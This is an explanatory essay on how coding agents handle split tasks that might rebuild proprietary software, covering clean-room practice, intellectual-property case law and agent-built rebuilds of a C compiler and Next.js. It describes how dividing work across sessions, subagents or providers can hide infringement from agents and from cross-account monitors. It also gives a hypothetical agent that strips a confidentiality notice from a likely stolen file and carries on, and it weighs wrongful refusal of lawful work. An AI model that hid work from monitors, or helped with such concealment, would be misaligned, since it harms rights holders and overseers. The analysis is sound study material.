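# How coding agents should handle split tasks that together reconstruct proprietary systems

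## What a split task is and which rights it can infringe

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and writes code over many steps with little supervision. Suppose a user gives an agent a folder of half-finished code and asks it to make 400 failing tests pass. Each test feeds a spreadsheet formula to the program and compares the answer with a stored value. The user does not say where the stored values came from. They may come from the user's own older product, which the user is moving to a new programming language, from a published standard, from a competitor's product that the user bought and ran on each formula, or from files that a competitor's employee took without permission. The agent would do much the same work in all four cases, but the law treats them very differently.

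A split task is a project divided among steps, sessions or agents, with only part of it visible from each, whether or not anyone means to hide the whole. Most split tasks are ordinary engineering, but a few rebuild a proprietary system, meaning software whose owner restricts copying, use or disclosure through copyright, secrecy or contract. In those cases, an agent can err by completing a step that serves an infringement it could reasonably have recognised (wrongful help) or by declining a step that the user has a right to request (wrongful refusal).

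### What a coding agent sees

One example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It is the software around the model, often called a harness, that supplies tools and manages the text the model receives. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the model can reach when a user starts Claude Code in a folder: the files there and in subfolders, other files if the user permits it, and any command the user could run in the terminal. The model also gets the recent version history, a file of standing instructions that the user writes, and notes that the agent saved during earlier work.

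A test suite is a set of automatic checks that a program gives the required output for each input. When a user asks an agent to fix failing tests, the agent typically runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. It can do all this without finding out where the tests came from, though it may come across evidence, such as a copyright notice at the top of a file, a competitor's product name in an error message, or a line in the version history about an imported folder.

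The agent also does not see facts outside the folder, such as the licence under which the user obtained the original program, any permission the owner gave, what colleagues are building elsewhere, or what the user will do with the finished code. Provenance, meaning where the material came from and on what terms somebody obtained it, depends largely on such facts. A note in the folder may describe the provenance, but the agent usually cannot check whether the note is accurate.

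An agent may also lack information from earlier sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it begins without memory of earlier runs unless files or notes carry it over. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers calling this the core challenge of long-running agents. Claude Code saves notes that partly make up for this. According to Anthropic's guide to the agent's memory, the notes can cover the user's role, ongoing work, and decisions that the agent could not work out from the code, which is where a project's purpose would appear. But the notes stay on one machine, they cover one repository (the store of a project's files and their history), and the user can edit or delete them. A developer who copies the project to a second computer starts the next session without them, and may not intend to conceal anything.

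### Three ways of dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, the user asks for every part in one session, first a file reader, then a formula engine, then the menus, and the agent could see the whole. This is harder in a long session, because Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when it outgrows the space available, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. A remark in the first hour about where a file came from could disappear the same way. The harness still keeps a full record, because it writes every message, command and result to a file on the user's computer.

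Work also spreads over several sessions, usually because the project is too big for one. Anthropic describes an experiment in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks and a second agent implemented them one feature at a time. AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk on the same method gives a browser, a Slack clone and a Salesforce clone as examples of the opening request. The method leaves the next session a feature list, a progress file and a record of which features pass their tests. An agent that joins late can learn from these files what the whole project is meant to build.

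If the user instead opens a separate folder for each task, the agent sees only the piece it is working on. The harness stores earlier transcripts but does not load them into a new session. The provider, the company that runs the model, handles requests from all the sessions and could in principle compare them.

The widest division spreads the work over several agents, and sometimes over several providers. Claude Code can start subagents, each with its own context. The parent agent gives each subagent a written prompt, and Anthropic tells developers to include every file path, error message and decision the subagent needs. Most subagents also receive the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of recent changes, but not the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. (A "fork", which copies the whole conversation, is the exception.) According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent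 also lacks the tool for asking the user questions. If the origin of the tests is in doubt, the subagent has to say so in its report and leave it to the parent to ask.

The parent agent, which hands out the work, is therefore best placed to see the whole task, but it receives only each subagent's final message, not the files the subagent opened. A subagent could read a page marked confidential and return a summary of the file format described there without mentioning the marking. A policy that relies on the parent's judgement therefore needs subagents to report signs of ownership, which the parent may not see otherwise.

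Claude Code also has an experimental feature that lets a lead session coordinate a team of other full sessions. The sessions can share a task list and message one another, so each can learn roughly what the others are building. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* states that the software keeps the list on the user's machine and never uploads it. The provider would see only the parts of the plan that appear in the agents' own conversations.

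When a user sends pieces to models from different companies, only the user, or the script the user wrote to distribute the work, has all of them. If the user instead works through several accounts with one provider, a monitor, which is a separate system that reads agents' activity and flags suspected misuse, can look across those accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that groups related transcripts from many accounts. It caught divided cyberattacks earlier than a monitor reading each transcript alone, although a determined attacker could still hide evidence from it. For rebuilt software, such a monitor might show that five accounts are writing one spreadsheet program, but it would not show whether the owner of the original had agreed.

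### Clean-room reimplementation

Software companies were dividing this kind of work for a legal reason long before coding agents existed. In clean-room reimplementation, people or agents who have not seen the original code work from a description to write a program that behaves the same way. The law firm Reed Smith describes a process with two teams and, in effect, three steps.

1. Observe: the first team studies the original program. It may confine itself to black-box observation, which Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, explains as watching inputs and outputs without looking inside. It may also examine the code, sometimes after decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into something close to readable source code.
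2. Specify: the same team writes down what the program does, and leaves out how the code does it.
3. Implement: a second team, whose members have never had access to the original code, writes a new program from that specification alone.

The separation matters mainly as evidence. Two programs that do the same job often resemble each other in places, and an owner who finds a resemblance will suspect copying. If records made at the time show that the second team had only the specification, the developer has a good answer. Reed Smith gives the example of a bank that still runs old software, written in COBOL, from a supplier that has gone out of business or keeps raising its fees. The method used to take two teams months or years, so taking a licence was usually cheaper. Agents have removed much of that work. Reed Smith leaves open whether agents can serve as both teams, and whether a model that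 may have been trained on the original code can count as clean.

A test suite can serve as the specification because each test specifies an input and the required output but not the code that connects them. It also has an advantage over a written description because an agent can check its work against the tests thousands of times without a person reading the results. Developers have since rebuilt substantial programs largely this way. The 400 spreadsheet tests would be an ordinary clean-room specification if someone with a lawful copy had produced them by typing in formulas and recording the answers.

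However, tests are themselves code that somebody wrote, so copying the owner's test files may infringe even where writing a program that passes them does not. A test written by someone looking at the source code may also reproduce internal names or long tables of constants from it, which the implementing agent would then receive along with the expected answers.

### Four protections

Clean-room work is a defence against a copyright claim. Other rights in the same software have different rules, and a step that is safe under one can breach another. The table summarises four of them, drawing mainly on the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) on computer programs and on the United States Code's definition of trade secret theft in *§1839. Definitions* (2021) and ban on circumvention in *Title 17—Copyrights*. Patents are a further risk, and clean-room work is no defence against them.

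| Protection | What it forbids | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying, translating, adapting or distributing the code, in whole or in part, without permission | Ideas, methods and functions; new code with the same behaviour |
| Trade secrets | Taking secret information by theft, deception or breach of a duty of secrecy; using it with reason to know that someone else did so | Reverse engineering by lawful means; working the secret out independently |
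| Contract or licence terms | Whatever the user agreed not to do, which may include reverse engineering | Acts outside the terms; in the EU, also studying and testing a program one may use, and limited decompilation, whatever the terms provide |
| Bans on breaking technical locks | Bypassing encryption or other access controls without the owner's authority; supplying tools made mainly for that | In the US, narrow exceptions, among them analysis that a lawful user needs to make an independently written program work with others |

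The first row matters most for telling lawful rebuilding from copying, because copyright protects a program's code but not its function. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for American juries, excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection. The EU directive likewise doesn't protect the ideas and principles behind a program, and the European Court of Justice's *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) applied this to a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files. A new spreadsheet program could therefore match the original on all 400 tests without infringing copyright in the code, while one that fails half of them may infringe because somebody pasted in part of the original. An agent can learn much more about infringement from where the code came from than from how closely its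 behaviour matches the original. Even a small piece of code can infringe, because the directive also reserves partial copying and translation to the owner. An agent that rewrites a single decompiled function in another programming language may be performing a restricted act.

Trade secret liability depends on how someone obtained the information. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* advises prosecutors that a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that reverse engineering could have revealed the secret. In a split task, a later recipient is liable under the statute for using a secret if they "knew or had reason to know" that it came from an improper source. Receiving only one piece is not a defence by itself, but the statute does not require every recipient to investigate the whole chain. The statute governs people and companies rather than software, but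 "reason to know" is still a sensible standard for an agent because it depends on the evidence that reached the recipient.

Contract terms are the hardest for an agent to judge because they differ from user to user and from place to place. The National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering Software, Without More, Not Trade Secret Misappropriation in California* reports that a court dismissed a trade secret claim even though the owner alleged reverse engineering in violation of the licence. Texas law permits reverse engineering "unless prohibited", according to Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials*, so a licence term may count for more there. In the EU, a term is void if it forbids a lawful user to observe, study or test the program. Refusing whenever a licence has a clause against reverse engineering would therefore wrong many European users, but ignoring such clauses would help some Americans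 break their contracts.

The exceptions for decompilation and for technical locks also limit what one worker may pass to the next. Under the European Union's directive, a lawful user may decompile only what is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others, and may share the results only when that purpose requires it. The United States Code sets a similar limit on sharing information learned by bypassing a lock. Leaving a file for the next session may therefore need a justification. Neither text addresses whether two agents working for one user count as separate recipients.

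Splitting up the work can therefore keep a project lawful or hide that it is unlawful. In a proper clean room, the implementing agent has a specification, a test suite and an empty repository, and has deliberately been kept from seeing the original code. A user with stolen source code can give an agent the same materials by having one session paraphrase the code function by function and calling the result a specification. A second session then implements it. If an agent refused every task whose origins it could not see, it would also refuse legitimate clean-room work. It cannot resolve its doubts by asking to compare its work with the original either, because reading that code would break the clean room.

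## Court cases in which dividing the work was lawful and in which it was not

Judges have ruled for decades on divided work done by people in the roles that agents now fill. Sometimes the division helped keep a developer within the law, because whoever wrote the new program never had the protected material. In other cases the work as a whole was unlawful even though each step looked permissible. Most of the favourable rulings concern copyright, while the unfavourable ones come from trade secret law and banking and depend much more on what each participant knew.

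### Division as protection

The best-known clean room, which was used to reproduce the BIOS of IBM's personal computer, never reached a court. The BIOS was a small program stored on a chip in the computer, which went on sale in 1981. It started the machine and passed instructions between other software and the keyboard, screen and disks. Programs written for the IBM PC often called it directly, so a rival computer could run them only if its own BIOS responded in the same way. IBM printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual that anyone could buy, but kept the copyright. In 1984 it sued two makers of compatible computers, Corona and Eagle, for copying the code, and both settled.

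Phoenix Software Associates wanted to sell a compatible BIOS to manufacturers that could not risk such a suit. One team of engineers read IBM's published listing and wrote a specification of what each routine had to do. A programmer who had never seen the listing then wrote code from the specification. Anyone with experience of the machine might have read the listing, so Phoenix reportedly recruited someone who had worked on a Texas Instruments chip instead. The company kept records of the process and bought insurance against a copyright claim.

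IBM never sued over the Phoenix BIOS, so the episode shows only what careful lawyers and an insurer thought would hold up in court. Phoenix went to considerable trouble to find a programmer who had not seen the original code. A model trained on large amounts of public code may already have seen the code it is asked to recreate, a concern that programmers raised in Doe v. GitHub, their suit over GitHub's coding assistant.

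A federal court in California considered clean-room code in NEC v. Intel, decided in February 1989. Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode of its 8086 and 8088 chips for NEC's V20 and V30. Microcode is the set of tiny instructions inside a processor that carry out its commands. NEC could not claim that it was unaware of Intel's microcode, because its engineer had studied it before writing his own. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel also pointed to similar errors in both versions, the unusual speed of NEC's work and what it called inadequate documentation. NEC answered that the hardware left its engineer little choice about how to write the instructions.

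NEC supported that answer with an experiment. An engineer who had the appropriate hardware, but no access to either company's microcode, wrote his own version. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, NEC claimed that the result was very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. If someone who could not have copied Intel's code still wrote much the same instructions, the chip's constraints probably explain the resemblance, and they could explain the resemblance in NEC's version too.

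Judge William Gray ruled that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. The trade site Smarter MSP describes the clean-room version as persuasive evidence in NEC's favour. Gray also found, Tech Monitor reported, that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by allowing chips to be distributed without a copyright notice. Even so, a lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* thought that protection for microcode would stop low-cost producers from simply duplicating Intel's chips.

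In NEC v. Intel, the designer of NEC's chip had seen the original. NEC used a clean room only years later, to produce evidence about the chip. A developer accused of copying today could repeat the experiment by giving a fresh agent session the specification and comparing the results. The owner could object that the agent's model was trained on the original, in which case the comparison would prove little.

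In a clean-room project, someone usually has to study the original first, and studying a compiled program may mean copying it. Such copying was at issue in Sega v. Accolade (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence, so its engineers disassembled Sega's game cartridges and wrote a manual describing what the console required. The trial judge ruled against Accolade. According to Microprocessor Report, she remarked that it could have "programmed in a 'clean room'" instead.

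The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision. It held that disassembly is fair use (the American exception for some unlicensed copying) when it is the only way to access a program's unprotected ideas and functions and the copier has a legitimate reason to seek them. The court also rejected the remark about clean rooms, because programmers in a clean room need a functional specification and Accolade could not have written one without disassembling something.

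The same court went further in Sony v. Connectix (2000). Connectix wrote software that ran PlayStation games on a Macintosh, and its engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS while they built and debugged a replacement. The court found fair use because the engineers copied the BIOS to reach its functional elements and the finished product contained none of Sony's code. It refused to base its decision on how many intermediate copies they had made.

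World Programming, a British company, wrote a program that ran scripts made for the SAS Institute's statistical software. Its engineers studied the original using a licensed copy. The European Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, and that a licensee may observe and test a program to learn its underlying ideas, even for a purpose outside the licence. In the United States, however, the trial judge ruled that World Programming had broken the licence, a jury found that it had obtained the licence by fraud, and in 2017 the Fourth Circuit upheld an award of about $79 million to SAS.

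In Google v. Oracle (2021), Google had written its own code to carry out Android's functions but had copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from Java. These lines name each function and state how a programmer calls it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers them. It held that Google's use was fair, in large part because the copying let programmers apply skills they already had to a new platform.

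These rulings make the first worker's task riskier than the second's. An agent that disassembles a program and writes the specification handles protected code. Under Sega, whether that is lawful depends on why the user wants the information and whether there was another way to get it. An agent that implements the specification usually handles nothing the owner can claim. The lack of a clean room is weak evidence of infringement, since neither NEC nor Connectix used one to make its product and both won. An agent that insisted on one would refuse much lawful work.

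### Permitted steps that add up to a wrong

Compulife, a small Florida software company, sells access to a database of life-insurance premiums. Its founder updates the database with a calculation method that only he knows how to use, and licensees receive the database in encrypted form. But the company also runs a free website where anyone can enter a birth date, sex, smoking status and similar details and get quotes from the same data. The site did not limit how many quotes a visitor could request.

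A group of competitors hired a hacker, whom the court records call Natal, to collect insurance data for their own quotation sites. According to Newsom (2020), writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, Natal used a bot to request quotes for every possible combination of personal details in two zip codes, one in New York and one in Florida. The bot saved more than 43 million quotes in four days, work that would have taken people thousands of hours.

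Any visitor could have made any one of these requests. The first trial judge ruled for the competitors because he reasoned that public quotes are not secrets. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit vacated that part of his judgment. It agreed that a single quote is not a trade secret, but held that taking enough of them must at some point amount to taking the database, because otherwise the law could not protect compilations. The trial court therefore had to decide whether the competitors had taken a large enough block of data and whether they had used improper means to get it. The appeals court added that collecting quotes by hand would hardly ever be improper, but that using a bot to collect more than any person could might well be.

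A second trial produced the opposite result, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed it in *Compulife Software, Inc v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024). The trial court had found that the scraping took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, but nobody established what share of the database that was. The court relied instead on the commercial effects. After the scraping, Compulife's revenue fell, fewer customers asked for free trials, and fewer of those who did went on to subscribe. The judgment awarded $184,225.87 in compensatory damages and $368,451.74 in punitive damages.

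The court's explanation of why this scraping was improper is less satisfying. Brasher accepted that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the modern internet depends on it. The court called this scraping deceptive because the competitors had copied the order and format of Compulife's code so that their requests would work. But any program that fills in a web form has to send the fields the form expects, so that reason would also cover many harmless scrapers. The volume of data and the competing use seem to explain the outcome better.

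*A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, also criticised the 2020 decision. One of the competitors asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an act that is lawful when a person does it by hand can become unlawful when a robot does it (Crouch, 2024). The competitor also argued that the ruling abandoned a clear rule that anyone may acquire public data. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in February 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Review of Trade Secret Web-Scraping Case*, 2025). The ruling therefore stands in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but courts elsewhere need not follow it.

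The ruling also leaves open how far its reasoning applies to black-box observation. The court did not consider the exception for reverse engineering because the competitors had not argued that they were doing it. A developer who types 400 formulas into a spreadsheet program and records the answers is learning how the program calculates, whereas Natal's bot was copying the stored premiums that Compulife sold. A test suite describes a function if its expected answers come from a formula that the new program will have to compute, but if it lists every entry of somebody's price table, an agent that makes the tests pass may simply be copying the table.

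The competitors won on copyright. They had copied 84 percent of the code behind Compulife's web form, but most of that code was material copyright does not protect, such as the obvious variable name "BirthYear". They had copied only 27 of the 347 lines that remained. The appeals court asked the trial judge to consider separately whether copyright protected the arrangement of the code as a whole, and the Southern District of Florida held in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2025) that it did not. Comparing the two sets of source code would have raised concern about this lawful copying without revealing the data collection that cost the competitors half a million dollars.

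Both Compulife rulings relied on a much older case about aerial photographs. In March 1969 two photographers in Beaumont, Texas, flew over a DuPont plant and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. DuPont had developed a secret process for making methanol, and parts of it were exposed from above because the plant was still under construction. The photographers argued that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and deceived nobody. Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Christopher*, Goldberg (1970) held that the flight was nevertheless an improper means of discovering a trade secret.

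This was also a split task. The photographs were useful only to a skilled person who could deduce the process from them, and the photographers were presumably not going to make methanol. The court held that DuPont had a valid claim against both the photographers and their client, who was "certainly aware" of how they had got the pictures. The court was ruling at an early stage and decided only that the case could go ahead. Under the opinion, a company may still analyse a rival's finished product, work out the process by its own research, and look at what the rival leaves in plain view.

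Goldberg drew the line where he did because a roof over the unfinished plant would have been enormously expensive, and he thought the law should not force companies to spend that much on guarding against spies. This reason fits Compulife less well, because a website can limit each visitor's requests fairly cheaply, although a determined scraper can get around the limit by using many addresses. Goldberg also wrote that the meaning of "improper" would vary with time, place and circumstances. That gives judges room to deal with new methods, but it gives an agent no rule to apply to a single request.

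### What a participant must know

Someone who copies protected code is liable for direct copyright infringement even if they honestly believed the code was free to use, although their innocence may reduce the damages. Liability for helping someone else infringe depends on the helper's state of mind. Trade secret liability requires that the person at least had reason to know the information came from an improper source.

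The Compulife defendants tried to use the division of labour as an excuse, saying they had bought the data from a third party without knowing its source. But one of them, Moses Newman, testified that he had watched Natal collect the data in a way consistent with scraping. David Rutstein, who ran the quotation sites, testified that the group had intended Natal to extract the data from an existing website.

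The defendants then argued about who was most to blame. David Rutstein had obtained Compulife's code for a related site with an email implying that he worked with a licensed customer. Newman had supervised the scraping at the direction of Rutstein and a fourth defendant, Aaron Levy. Binyomin Rutstein, David's son, had mainly lent his name, his company and his insurance licence. Brasher held all of them jointly and severally liable, which means that Compulife could collect the whole sum from any one of them, even one who had played a small part. Under Florida law it was enough that they had acted together and caused a single injury. Each defendant, however, had knowingly joined the scheme, or at least had taken part in it and benefited from it.

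Some participants deliberately avoid learning the facts. The Supreme Court defined this wilful blindness for civil cases in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired an American lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's, and he found no problem.

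Pentalpha was accused of inducing its American customers to infringe, which requires knowledge that their acts would infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness, in which someone knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway, meets this standard. Pentalpha met both conditions, partly because it had kept the one important fact from its lawyer.

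The lawyer was in much the same position as an agent given one piece of a project. He did competent work on what he received, and nobody held him responsible for what his client had left out. The Court blamed the client, which had divided up the information.

Programmers in a clean room deliberately avoid seeing the owner's code so that they don't copy it. Wilful blindness would concern how the specification was produced, which they have no need to avoid learning and which a well-run clean room records. But if the specification includes a page marked as a competitor's confidential document, a programmer who suspects that someone stole it, and therefore tells colleagues not to explain where it came from, is much closer to Pentalpha.

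Banking law deals with divided transactions most directly. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code makes it a crime to "structure" transactions to evade the report, for instance by splitting a deposit of $18,000 into two of $9,000. Under Treasury regulations, the parts can be of any size and can go to several banks on several days. The offence depends on the person's purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong. Splitting up deposits to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was honestly earned.

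In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000 brought $100,000 in cash to pay down the debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he used the cash to buy cashier's checks from different banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that splitting up the transactions to avoid a report was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the person meant to evade the report.

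No single bank that the gambler visited could have seen the pattern. The regulations require a bank to add up transactions across its branches when it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, but it need not find out what the customer did at other banks. A separate rule requires it to report transactions of $5,000 or more that it has reason to suspect are structured.

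In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), the First Circuit upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's cash withdrawals at the time. On 31 occasions the customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 by handing one teller several checks at once, each for less than that sum. The court approved an instruction that told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, so the bank could not escape conviction because one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a jury combine the innocent knowledge of several employees to find that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

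### What carries over to an agent

All these rules bind people and firms. An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so a court would consider whether the user is liable, and perhaps the company that runs the model. The rules are still useful for writing a policy because they show what judges and legislators thought it was fair to expect of someone who sees only part of a transaction.

The duty to combine visible facts is the easiest to apply to coding agents. A teller who receives three checks from one customer at once cannot treat them as unrelated. Similarly, if a user mentions in the first hour that a folder came from a former employer's private repository, and in the fifth hour asks the agent to translate one function from that folder, the agent should connect the two. It should also take into account notes from earlier sessions and reports from subagents. But an agent has no reason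 to search for other sessions that it cannot see, just as a bank need not search for deposits at its competitors. The model's provider is more like a bank with many branches, but none of these cases decides whether a court would combine what separate sessions revealed to the provider.

Dividing a sum to avoid a bank report is an offence whatever the source of the money, but copyright law has no such offence, and dividing the work to keep one programmer away from the original is good practice. An agent that treated a narrow request or an unexplained specification as a sign of evasion would have turned away the programmer who wrote the Phoenix BIOS. Banks also have a reporting threshold and a government office to report to, while an agent has no figure above which a piece of software becomes suspicious. But just as banks can often complete a transaction that they report, an agent can usually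 do the work and still raise its doubt, by asking the user where the material came from or stating the doubt in its final message.

Wilful blindness can be applied to an agent even though it is hard to say whether a model believes anything, because the record of a session shows what the agent read and what it did next. If an agent opens a file with a competitor's confidentiality notice at the top, writes that the file is probably stolen, deletes the notice and carries on, it has given wrongful help by any reasonable standard. Declining to open the original source code because the agent is working in a clean room is not comparable, and neither is forgetting an earlier session, since the agent did not choose to forget.

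Compulife shows that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on facts that may be in another session. Suppose a user asks one session for a function that fills in a web form, another for a loop over every combination of age, sex and smoking status, and a third for a database to store the results. Price-comparison services, academic researchers and companies testing their own sites all ask for the same things. An agent could notice that the program will copy everything behind somebody else's form only if it saw the whole loop and the web address in the same session. It could then reasonably ask who runs the site and what the data is for. The agent designing the database would have no basis for asking even that.

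If the user gives a plausible answer, the agent can usually rely on it. The Compulife defendants argued that the company had guarded its secret carelessly because an employee had believed David Rutstein's misleading email. Brasher disagreed, because it was not unreasonable to assume that someone asking for help on a licensee's behalf worked for that licensee. A user who lies to an agent about permission is responsible for the lie, unless the agent already has evidence that the answer is false.

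An agent should also be modest about its ability to settle close cases. The Compulife suits began in 2016, and the last copyright ruling came in 2025. Two trial judges heard witnesses and read both sets of code, but reached opposite conclusions about the trade secret. An agent with one piece of a project and a few minutes to decide will not do better, so it should refuse only when the evidence in its own session is clear.

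## Software rebuilt from its test suite: a C compiler and Next.js

In February 2026, two developers publicly explained how they used coding agents to recreate large, existing kinds of software. One produced a new C compiler, and the other a substitute for Next.js, a website framework. Both described what each agent received and left for the next, so their accounts show how split work looks from inside a single session when nobody is hiding anything.

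### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports setting 16 agents to write a compiler for the C language from scratch. The aim was to test how much agents could do without supervision, and the hardest program the compiler was meant to handle was the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks the agents ran for nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests of GCC, the standard free compiler. It could also build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor.

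No agent was in charge. Each worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a copy of the shared repository. Each agent's prompt contained a statement of the problem and instructions to break the work into small pieces. The agents then repeated a short cycle.

1. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file, for instance one named "parse_if_statement", to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software makes the second choose another.
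2. The agent does the work, merges in the changes that other agents have made, uploads the result and deletes the text file.
3. The harness starts a new session in a fresh container, and the new session looks for a task of its own.

The new session had only the prompt, the code, the version history, and the progress files that Carlini had told the agents to keep up to date. An agent stuck on a bug would often leave a list of approaches that had failed. Carlini set up no other way for the agents to communicate. For much of the project, an agent read the notes, picked a failing test and tried to make it pass. It might skip most of the other tests, because a quick option ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them, with a different sample for each agent.

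The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it was one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini got around this with a new harness that used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, the harness could give some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

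This is black-box observation of GCC. An agent could rebuild a commercial compiler in the same way, but while GCC's licence lets anyone run it for any purpose, a commercial licence may forbid using the product to develop a competitor. Even so, comparing a program with commercial rivals is a normal way to test it. SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on their free, widely used database and on four others, including Oracle's and Microsoft's, to check that they return the same answers.

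Carlini calls the compiler a "clean-room implementation" and explains that the agents had no internet access, so they could not look up another compiler's code while they worked. But the model had very probably seen such code in training, because the source code of GCC and several other compilers is public. Phoenix applied a stricter standard when it looked for a BIOS programmer who had never read IBM's listing. Nobody had a secret to protect in Carlini's case, but GCC's licence sets conditions for distributing copies of its code, and the lack of internet access would not settle a dispute over whether the new compiler contained any of it.

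### Next.js in a week

Vercel makes Next.js and earns money by hosting websites built with it. The code is open source, but its build step produced files in an undocumented format that suited Vercel's servers. Cloudflare, a rival host, wanted to run those websites too. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* presents Cloudflare's solution, vinext, which gives programmers the same functions under the same names as Next.js but uses Vite, a common build tool, underneath.

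Faulkner, an engineering manager, saved the first piece of code on 13 February and announced vinext less than two weeks later. Building it took under a week and more than 800 agent sessions, and cost about $1,100 in model fees. By then vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js 16 interface. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that vinext has about 67,000 lines of code, compared with 194,000 for the core of Next.js, and that it did not have to support older features.

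After a couple of hours planning the design with the model, Faulkner gave it one task at a time. The agent wrote the code along with tests for it. If the test suite passed, the change went in, and if not, the agent received the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes. The suite grew to more than 2,000 tests, some of which came directly from Next.js's own repository, with attribution. (The rewrite of chardet, a Python library, also relied on the original's tests.)

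One of Faulkner's sample tasks is to implement the "next/navigation shim", a small module with three named functions that replaces the Next.js one. An agent given this task would see a competitor's product named in the request and might find the competitor's tests in the folder. Faulkner also noticed that the model sometimes read the internals of Next.js to work out a bug, so the project was not a clean room even in Carlini's loose sense. The motive was also openly commercial.

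The agent could have settled most of its doubts by reading the Next.js licence, which allows anyone to copy and modify the code, provided they keep the copyright notice. A policy of refusing any task that names a rival or uses tests from a rival's repository would have blocked the project for no good reason. If Next.js were proprietary, those same signs would give an agent good reason to stop and ask.

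Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, attacked vinext as insecure and associated it with "vibe coding", slang for accepting a model's code without understanding it. Gergely thought the security criticism was fair, because Cloudflare's announcement mentioned customers running vinext in production at the start but disclosed only much further down that its example was a beta site. Gergely does not report Rauch complaining about copying. Cloudflare had called the first version experimental. Version 1.0, which Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes as ready for production, came seven months later.

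Vercel went ahead with sharing its tests with other hosting companies just after a rival had used them to build a substitute for Next.js. A month after the announcement, Lai and Kasper (2026) said in *Next.js Across Platforms* that the Next.js team had made its test suite available to these companies, which can use it to check the adapters they write to connect Next.js to their own servers. According to Netlify's *The Next.js adapter API just shipped, here’s what’s next*, the suite has more than 9,000 tests, and the Next.js team removed assumptions specific to Vercel and documented how outsiders could run the suite. The collaboration began before vinext existed, so it was not a reply to Cloudflare, and an adapter runs Next.js rather than replacing it.

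### How much of a program its tests contain

The Next.js documentation calls the adapter test suite "the contract" for hosting companies. An adapter supports Next.js if and only if it passes, and performance is judged separately. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, went further, claiming that a comprehensive test suite is enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch.

The two projects suggest that a good test suite helps agents rebuild software, but not that it is enough on its own. Faulkner credits the Next.js rebuild to the test suite, thorough documentation, Vite and a capable model, and thinks the work would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing. The model also knew Next.js from its training data, which would not be true of a company's internal software. For the C compiler, Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment,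 because an agent with a faulty check will solve the wrong problem.

Tests that check a program's output do not measure its speed. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all its tests, but with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. It also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on some processors, because the code it generated for that stage was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

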